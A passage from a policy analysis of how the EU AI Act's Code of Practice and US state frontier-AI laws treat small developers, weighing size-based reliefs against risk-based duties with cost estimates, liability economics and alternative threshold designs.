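Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. They argued that a high trigger would spare start-ups, reduce the pressure towards market concentration, and let regulators focus on the few companies that matter most. They offered the figure only as an illustration, and suggested that lawmakers could use spending on compute instead, or combine several tests.

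### A laboratory with money but no sales

A revenue test would miss a developer with plenty of money but little revenue. Suppose the laboratory with 100 staff, €4 million in revenue and €1 billion in the bank spends €300 million on computing and €100 million on everything else in one year, and trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The table shows which tests would bring the laboratory under the main safety duties.

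| Test | Covered? |
|---|---|
| AI Act: more than 10^25 operations | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first written: more than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million on computing in total | Yes |
| SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act: more than $500 million in revenue | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: more than $1 billion a year on research and development | No |

A spending test would cover this laboratory only if lawmakers set the threshold low enough. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, the laboratory could stay below it by spreading its spending over three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan say frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a company could build one and stay under their sample figure. New York's original test would easily have covered the laboratory, but the amendment removed that test.

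Safe Superintelligence shows how far the gap could extend. The founders of this well-funded start-up plan to sell nothing until they have built a safe superintelligence. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations would make the company a frontier developer, because the state laws apply from the start of training. But without sales or an affiliate with large revenue, it could not become a large frontier developer, so the laws would not require it to write a safety framework before it built superintelligence.

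One advantage of the revenue test is that a regulator can check revenue in a company's accounts, whereas spending is easier to disguise, for example if an investor supplies computing at a discount. Revenue is also a rough guide to reach, since a company that earns $500 million usually has many users who could misuse its model or suffer when it fails. A laboratory without customers is less dangerous in that respect, but it could still have a model stolen or lose control of one during testing.

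Lawmakers could keep the convenient revenue test and close most of the gap by adding a spending test. A developer would count as large if it either had $500 million in revenue or spent, say, $100 million a year on computing. The laboratory in the example would then owe the full duties, while a start-up that fine-tunes other companies' models would still owe none.

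## Whether relief for size conflicts with duties set by risk

Suppose a company with 100 employees and a company with 10,000 each release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of helping criminals carry out a cyberattack that does €10 billion of damage. The expected harm from each model is €10 million a year. A hospital that loses its computer systems in such an attack suffers just as much whichever company trained the model.

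When a small and a large provider's models pose the same systemic risk, the AI Act supports both treating the providers alike and treating them differently. Article 56(2)(d) ties the handling of systemic risk to the severity and probability of harm, but Article 56(5) lets codes of practice ask for less reporting from the smaller provider.

### Why there may be no conflict

The two principles are compatible if risk decides what a company must achieve and size decides only how it organises and documents the work. Similarly, EU food hygiene law may let a small café keep simpler records than a factory, but it requires the café's food to be just as safe.

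The Code's text supports this view well. Samwald and colleagues wrote in recital (i) that signatories interpret every commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". Under recital (a), signatories will often need measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. That exception helps a company with a weak model, whatever its headcount. Measure 8.2 also ties the people, money and computing power a company gives its risk staff to the risks of its models. The company of 100 people therefore can't argue that one safety researcher is enough because a company of 10,000 might have 100 researchers.

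The same principle limits the reliefs. A small company may cut detail from its Model Report only if the AI Office can still judge whether the risks are acceptable. Its head of research may also serve as risk officer only if that is appropriate for the risks its models pose.

But the company applies these limits to itself just before a release, when it has the most to gain from interpreting them generously. By the time the AI Office objects, the model may have thousands of users.

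### Testing each relief

A relief conflicts with risk-based duties if it could let an unacceptable risk go unnoticed or let a company leave a known risk in place. The table applies this test to the reliefs in the Safety and Security chapter.

| Relief for the small company | Could a risk go unnoticed? | Could a known risk go unmitigated? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office support for monitoring and outside testing | No, support makes detection more likely | No |
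| One board member, not a committee, oversees risk | Possibly, if that member lacks time or expertise | Possibly, if nobody else on the board presses management |
| The risk officer may also run research | Yes | Yes, if she plays down a risk to keep a release date |
| The board checks the process without an audit team | Yes, if it relies on management's account | Yes, for the same reason |
| A less detailed Model Report | The company's own tests are unaffected, but the AI Office could miss a mistake | Yes, if the Office would otherwise have stepped in |

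None of these reliefs lets a company release a model whose risks it has found unacceptable, because Measure 4.2 forbids that for every signatory. The danger is that the company misses a risk or persuades itself to dismiss one.

A shorter report can leave out details that would reveal a weak test. Suppose a large company and a small one each test a model on 20 simulated cyberattacks and set a limit of eight successful attacks. Each model completes two. The large company reports that its testers gave the model one hour per attack and did not let it run its own scripts. A specialist at the AI Office would see that a real attacker could get much more out of the model, and would ask for a better test. The small company ran the same test but reports only the score and a one-line description. If allowed to run scripts, its model might complete ten attacks, which is over the limit, and neither the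 company nor the Office would know.

Measure 7.3 offers some protection here. A Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A careful reader might notice from the samples that the model never ran a script. A small company doesn't need to reduce detail by sending fewer samples, because copying five transcripts takes minutes.

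Because all the reliefs apply to the same company at once, together they weaken oversight more than the size of each one suggests. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a company's risk assessment contains a serious mistake, and that a separate risk officer, an audit team and the AI Office each have an independent 50% chance of catching it. At a large company with all three checks, the mistake goes undetected 12.5% of the time. A small company has no separate risk officer or audit team, and its shorter report might lower the Office's chance to 30%, so the mistake goes undetected 70% of the time. The example leaves out the small company's board and outside evaluators, who would also catch some mistakes.

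Relief for size is compatible with duties set by risk in testing, safeguards and security, where the Code's only allowance for size is offers of help. The tension is in governance, where a small company may have fewer people checking its judgement.

### Why harm does not shrink with headcount

The Code itself contains this conflict. Recital (c) ties the level of detail in reports to systemic risk, so the two companies, whose models pose equal risk, should write equally detailed reports. Commitment 7 lets the smaller company write less. A lawyer can reconcile the two passages because a specific commitment normally prevails over a general recital. But that doesn't explain why the AI Office should know less about one model than about another that is equally risky.

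Having fewer customers limits the harm a company can do only for some risks, which weakens the argument that small companies should get relief because they usually have fewer customers. Appendix 1 of the chapter distinguishes risks that grow with a model's reach from risks that grow with its capabilities, and notes that a few people can sometimes cause disproportionate harm. Manipulating an election requires a large audience, but a single user might be enough to build a biological weapon. A thief who copies a model's weights can misuse them even if the company has no customers.

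Headcount is also a poor guide to how many people use a company's product. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. A company whose model has few users can already argue for lighter duties because the risk is lower, so it doesn't need separate relief for its size.

*From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface (Prović, 2025), argues that whether the Code works will depend on how willing and able the authorities are to enforce it. The AI Office has few staff and can't test every model itself, so Model Reports help it decide which ones to examine more closely. If new and inexperienced companies send the shortest reports, the Office will know least about the assessments most likely to contain mistakes.

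Small companies are also less able to cover for the loss of a specialist. If a tenth of staff work on safety, a company of 10,000 has 1,000 safety staff and a company of 100 has ten. Divided among the four risks that every signatory must consider, those ten people amount to two or three per risk. If the only biosecurity expert resigns two weeks before a release, the company may have nobody left who can judge whether its biological tests were sound.

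None of this proves that small developers are more careless. In a company of 100, a safety researcher may be able to go straight to the chief executive and stop a release, while a warning at a large company can get lost between departments. The break-ins that prompted the AI Office's safety questions in August 2026 involved models from two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The case against relief is that a small company has fewer people to catch a mistake, even if it makes no more mistakes than a large one.

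### Companies that cannot pay for the damage

A company that has to compensate its victims has a reason to be careful even without a regulator, but that reason is weaker for a company that could never pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people and firms behave when they are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot fully pay the damages they would owe.

His argument works as follows. A company spends *x* on precautions, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. The accident would cause harm *h*. The best level of precaution for society as a whole minimises the total of both costs:

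x + p(x) × h

If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it faces the same sum and chooses the same level. But a company with assets *y* that are smaller than *h* can lose only *y*, so it minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) × y

Each extra euro of precaution now saves the company less, so it stops spending sooner.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the accident would cost €1 billion and has a 10% probability without precautions, and that each additional €1.4 million spent on precautions halves that probability (formally, p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/2), with x in millions of euros).

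| Company's assets | What it spends on precautions | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | Nothing | 10% |
| €50 million | €1.8 million | 4% |
| €200 million | €4.6 million | 1% |
| €1 billion or more | €7.8 million | 0.2% |

In this example, a company with €50 million is 20 times as likely to cause the accident as one that can pay in full. Headcount isn't part of the calculation, so the laboratory with 100 staff and €1 billion would at first take as much care as a technology giant. If it spends €400 million a year on research and raises no more money, after two years it will have €200 million left and less reason to take precautions. For the €10 billion cyberattack, even the full €1 billion would cover only a tenth of the damage.

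However, *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that if the people who might cause harm are risk averse, some who could not pay for it in full may spend more on precautions than some who could. A founder with her life savings in the company may well be risk averse enough to do this. Her investors probably aren't, since a venture fund with stakes in 50 start-ups expects most of them to fail.

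Liability is also an incomplete deterrent in the EU. The AI Act provides for fines but does not compensate victims, and the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Victims have to rely on product liability law and the ordinary law of each member state. The maximum fine under the Act, €15 million for most small providers, is far smaller than the harm a systemic-risk model could do.

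Duties that apply before release, such as testing and independent review, therefore matter most for companies with few assets. This is a strong argument against relaxing those duties for small companies, although it applies fully only to those with little money as well as few staff.

Governments could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that such requirements may improve decisions about risky activities but can keep parties with few assets out of them. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, and to weaken it when the insurer can't. A small AI developer's insurer would need something like a full Model Report to set the premium, so the developer could end up writing for its insurer the details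 it had left out of its report to the AI Office.

### Fixed costs and large incumbents

The best argument for relief is that much of the work is the same for small and large companies. A company with 100 employees and one with 10,000 each need one safety framework, one set of cyberattack tests and one search for outside evaluators. If this costs €4 million a year, the smaller company spends €40,000 per employee and the larger one €400.

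*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that outside reviews of whether a developer follows its own safety rules may take more money and management time than smaller AI companies can spare, because some of both is needed however narrow the review. The paper suggests that a company could choose a more minimal review, or find and fix problems itself before the reviewers arrive.

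Heavy fixed costs can also protect the companies that already dominate a market. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations in Germany and elsewhere. Interviewees reported that clients increasingly chose large providers because they assumed these were more compliant. The sample is small and the evidence concerns perceptions, mostly about AI systems, but customers choosing a model could easily reason the same way. The Code lists "concentration of power" among the examples of risks that signatories should consider, although this refers to risks that stem from a model, not to market structure.

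Relief may also improve safety by keeping small companies in the Code. ACT, the app developers' trade group, warned that a vague and unpredictable exception could discourage small companies from engaging with it. A company that stays out must still meet the Article 55 duties, but it has not promised to send the AI Office a Model Report before release. If 72 pages would keep a small company out, the Office would learn more from a 12-page report than from none.

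This argument is weaker for systemic-risk models than for AI products in general, because few companies with little money can train one. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* noted that a rule aimed at models costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train would automatically exempt smaller developers, which is attractive for competition. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a similar point in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He called at least slightly higher compliance burdens reasonable for these models, because only a small number of companies can afford to make them.

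### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the Code costs a provider of a systemic-risk model. The figures people quote usually refer to something else. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), for example, cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models and an overhead of up to 17% on development costs. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces the 17% to a study the Commission ordered before proposing the Act, where it was the upper figure for high-risk systems. The Commission's own impact assessment gave 6–10%, also for high-risk systems. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so neither percentage can describe the cost of the Code.

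The closest cost estimate is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft. That article would have required testing with independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published the memo as negotiators were preparing for the final talks on the Act, and used it to recommend stricter rules than those then under discussion.

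For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the memo assumed five extra staff for three months of internal evaluation, at San Francisco salaries. It lengthened this period by a third for each tenfold increase in compute. It then added the price of an outside evaluation, estimated from talks with experts and costs in comparable industries, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Finally, it compared the total with the investment needed to build the model.

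| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible, but its figures also support the other side's main premise. Compute rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. A developer of smaller models therefore pays a much larger share, though still a low one.

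There are three reasons to think that the share would be higher for a small company under the Code:

- **The investment figure is generous.** At 10^25 operations, it comes to €234 million, of which €192 million is for buying chips and other hardware, all charged to a single model. If the company rents its chips for the $21 million estimated earlier and pays the memo's €41 million in salaries, the investment is about €60 million and the share rises to 1.6%.
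- **The memo counts only extra work.** It assumes that the developer already has a team trying to break its models. A company releasing its first systemic-risk model may have to hire that team.
- **The Code covers more.** The memo left out protecting the weights against professional hackers, monitoring the model after release and giving outside evaluators free access.

As a rough estimate, the company of 100 might employ ten safety staff and five security staff. At €200,000 each, they would cost €3 million a year, and evaluators, security reviews and computing for tests might add €1 million. The total is about 7% of the €60 million, and the share would be smaller if the company also counted its experiments and failed runs. It could probably raise the money, but finding 15 specialists would be harder, since they would make up 15% of its workforce.

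The costs also recur. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique of New York's law. Its author had earlier asked leading language models to estimate the costs of three AI bills. The models often gave initial costs similar to the official estimates but higher ongoing costs. Such guesses are weak evidence, but the point about ongoing costs is plausible for the Code, because monitoring and updates continue for as long as a model is on the market.

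The Code's relief for small companies removes little of this cost. Doing without a separate risk officer and two auditors would save about €0.6 million a year at the same salaries, and a shorter Model Report would save perhaps a few weeks of writing. The company would still need its safety and security staff, tests and monitoring. The relief also weakens some of the checks on the company's judgement.

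### Staying small to avoid a rule

Relief that ends at a certain size can give companies a reason not to grow. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. A firm of that size must, for example, follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals and set up committees that represent its workers.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. An unusually large number of firms had just under 50 employees, and the number dropped sharply at the threshold. By comparing this pattern with a model of how large firms would otherwise have grown, they estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced welfare by 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the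 cost. Much of the loss came from productive firms that stayed smaller than they would have without the rules.

The result probably carries over only weakly to the Code. A systemic-risk provider keeps its relief until it outgrows the small mid-cap class, so the staff limit that matters is 750. At €200,000 per person, a company of 749 spends about €150 million a year on staff, and the €0.6 million relief is 0.4% of that. A company competing to build better models is very unlikely to forgo its 750th employee to keep that relief. The two-period rule also gives it time before it loses the status.

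Companies are more likely to behave this way around the compute threshold. A company that plans a run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations could cut it to 9.5 × 10^24, lose little capability and avoid all the Article 55 duties, which in the example cost about €4 million a year. *Red Teaming AI Policy* says such incentives cause "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Companies facing high costs are tempted to get around as many of the Act's requirements as they can, while heavy penalties give them reason to obey its literal wording. Nobody has measured whether developers do this with compute, and many don't publish the figures that a study would need.

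Size-based relief could also change who does the risky work. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that large American companies had responded to liability by leaving hazardous work to small firms with few assets. An AI company could similarly pay a small laboratory to train and release a model under the laboratory's name. The EU's ownership rules would stop this only if the larger company held a large enough stake in the laboratory. Stricter governance rules for the laboratory would remove part of the incentive.

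### Other ways to design relief

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) offers a useful standard for judging ways to help small companies other than the Code's reliefs, although its subject is the fairness of AI decisions in organisations generally. It supports lighter procedures for small organisations, depending on how severe the risk is, how many people are affected and whether a decision can be undone. It opposes waiving minimum safeguards for fundamental rights solely because they are expensive.

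| Design | What the company of 100 would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Relief that ends at systemic risk | Nothing | Also burdens companies well behind the frontier |
| Publicly supported evaluation | Free or subsidised testing | Takes staff and money from the AI Office |
| More time | Later deadlines for paperwork | The Office sees the full report later |
| A size test based on capital or compute | Relief only if it has little money | Favours the companies least able to pay for damage |
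| A joint test of size and low risk | Relief only if its model is clearly less dangerous | The Office has to judge the risk first |

Relief for size could end once a model is classed as having systemic risk. Lawmakers already set this limit on open-source models' exemption from the documentation duties, and the AI Office proposed it in January 2025 for the short list of scraped websites. Applied to the Code, it would remove the conflict completely, but it would cost the company of 100 in the example about €0.6 million a year. Its weakness is that as training gets cheaper, more small companies with models far behind the frontier will cross the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. They would lose their relief without posing much danger.

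Publicly supported evaluation would hold small companies to the same standard but use public money to cover part of the cost. At The Future Society's price of €138,000 per outside evaluation, testing one model from each of ten small companies would cost about €1.4 million. Even five times that would be a small sum for the EU. The shortage of skilled evaluators is a bigger constraint than money, and the AI Office would be helping companies that it also supervises. It could reduce both problems by paying independent evaluators from a fixed list. Companies could also share the cost among themselves, since recital (e) of the Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

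A small company could get 30 business days after release to deliver its full Model Report instead of 15, provided that the interim report still gave the reasons for proceeding. This would help a company whose few experts are busy with the release. Extra time for the tests would be a mistake if the model were already on the market, because users would face the risks before anyone had measured them. Some civil society groups interviewed by Hacker and colleagues suggested a temporary moratorium for SMEs as a targeted alternative to postponing the Act's deadlines for everyone. For a systemic-risk model, a moratorium would have the same problem as late testing.

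The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes another way to give companies more time, "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. This would reduce the disadvantage to small companies. Triggers would work for documentation, since a language model can already turn test records into a draft report. They are a poor fit for safety testing, because lawmakers would be waiting for more capable models before requiring anyone to test whether capable models are dangerous.

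**A size test based on capital or compute.** A spending limit would stop the laboratory with €1 billion from counting as small. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Spending fits that description fairly well, but companies can disguise it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers seven principles for counting it consistently. A limit should also cover cheap copies of expensive models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the text of New York's law at the time covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

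The larger problem, which follows from Shavell's analysis, is that a capital test gives relief to the poorest companies, which have the least to lose from causing a disaster. It would be fairer than the present test, because the help would go to companies that need it, but not safer. Such a threshold can also move easily in negotiations. In California, lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

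EU banking law has used a joint test of size and low risk since 2019. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank counts as "small and non-complex" only if its assets have averaged no more than €5 billion over four years and its business is simple. It must have a small trading book and few derivatives, do most of its business in Europe, and not use internal models to calculate its capital requirements. The supervisor can still refuse the status because of the bank's risk profile. Banks that qualify report and disclose less and may use a simpler formula for stable funding, but they must meet the same minimum capital ratios as other banks.

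A similar rule for AI could let an SME or small mid-cap use the simpler governance arrangements and the shorter Model Report only if:

1. its model scored clearly below the leading models on tests for each of the four risks that every signatory must consider;
2. an outside evaluator had confirmed the results; and
3. the AI Office had not objected.

The company of 100 in the opening example would not qualify, because its model is as dangerous as the large company's, but a company of the same size with a model behind the frontier would qualify. Few companies might benefit, because one whose model is far enough behind can try to leave the systemic-risk class. Those that did benefit would include companies whose models are slightly too strong to escape the classification but too weak to cause the worst harms.

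The AI Office could introduce much of this through guidance, without waiting for a new Code. It could say that it is not appropriate for a head of research to double as risk officer for a model near the frontier, and that a shorter report must still explain how the company ran its tests. Limiting the shorter report to companies with clearly weaker models would probably require changing Commitment 7, since it mentions only size and capacity.
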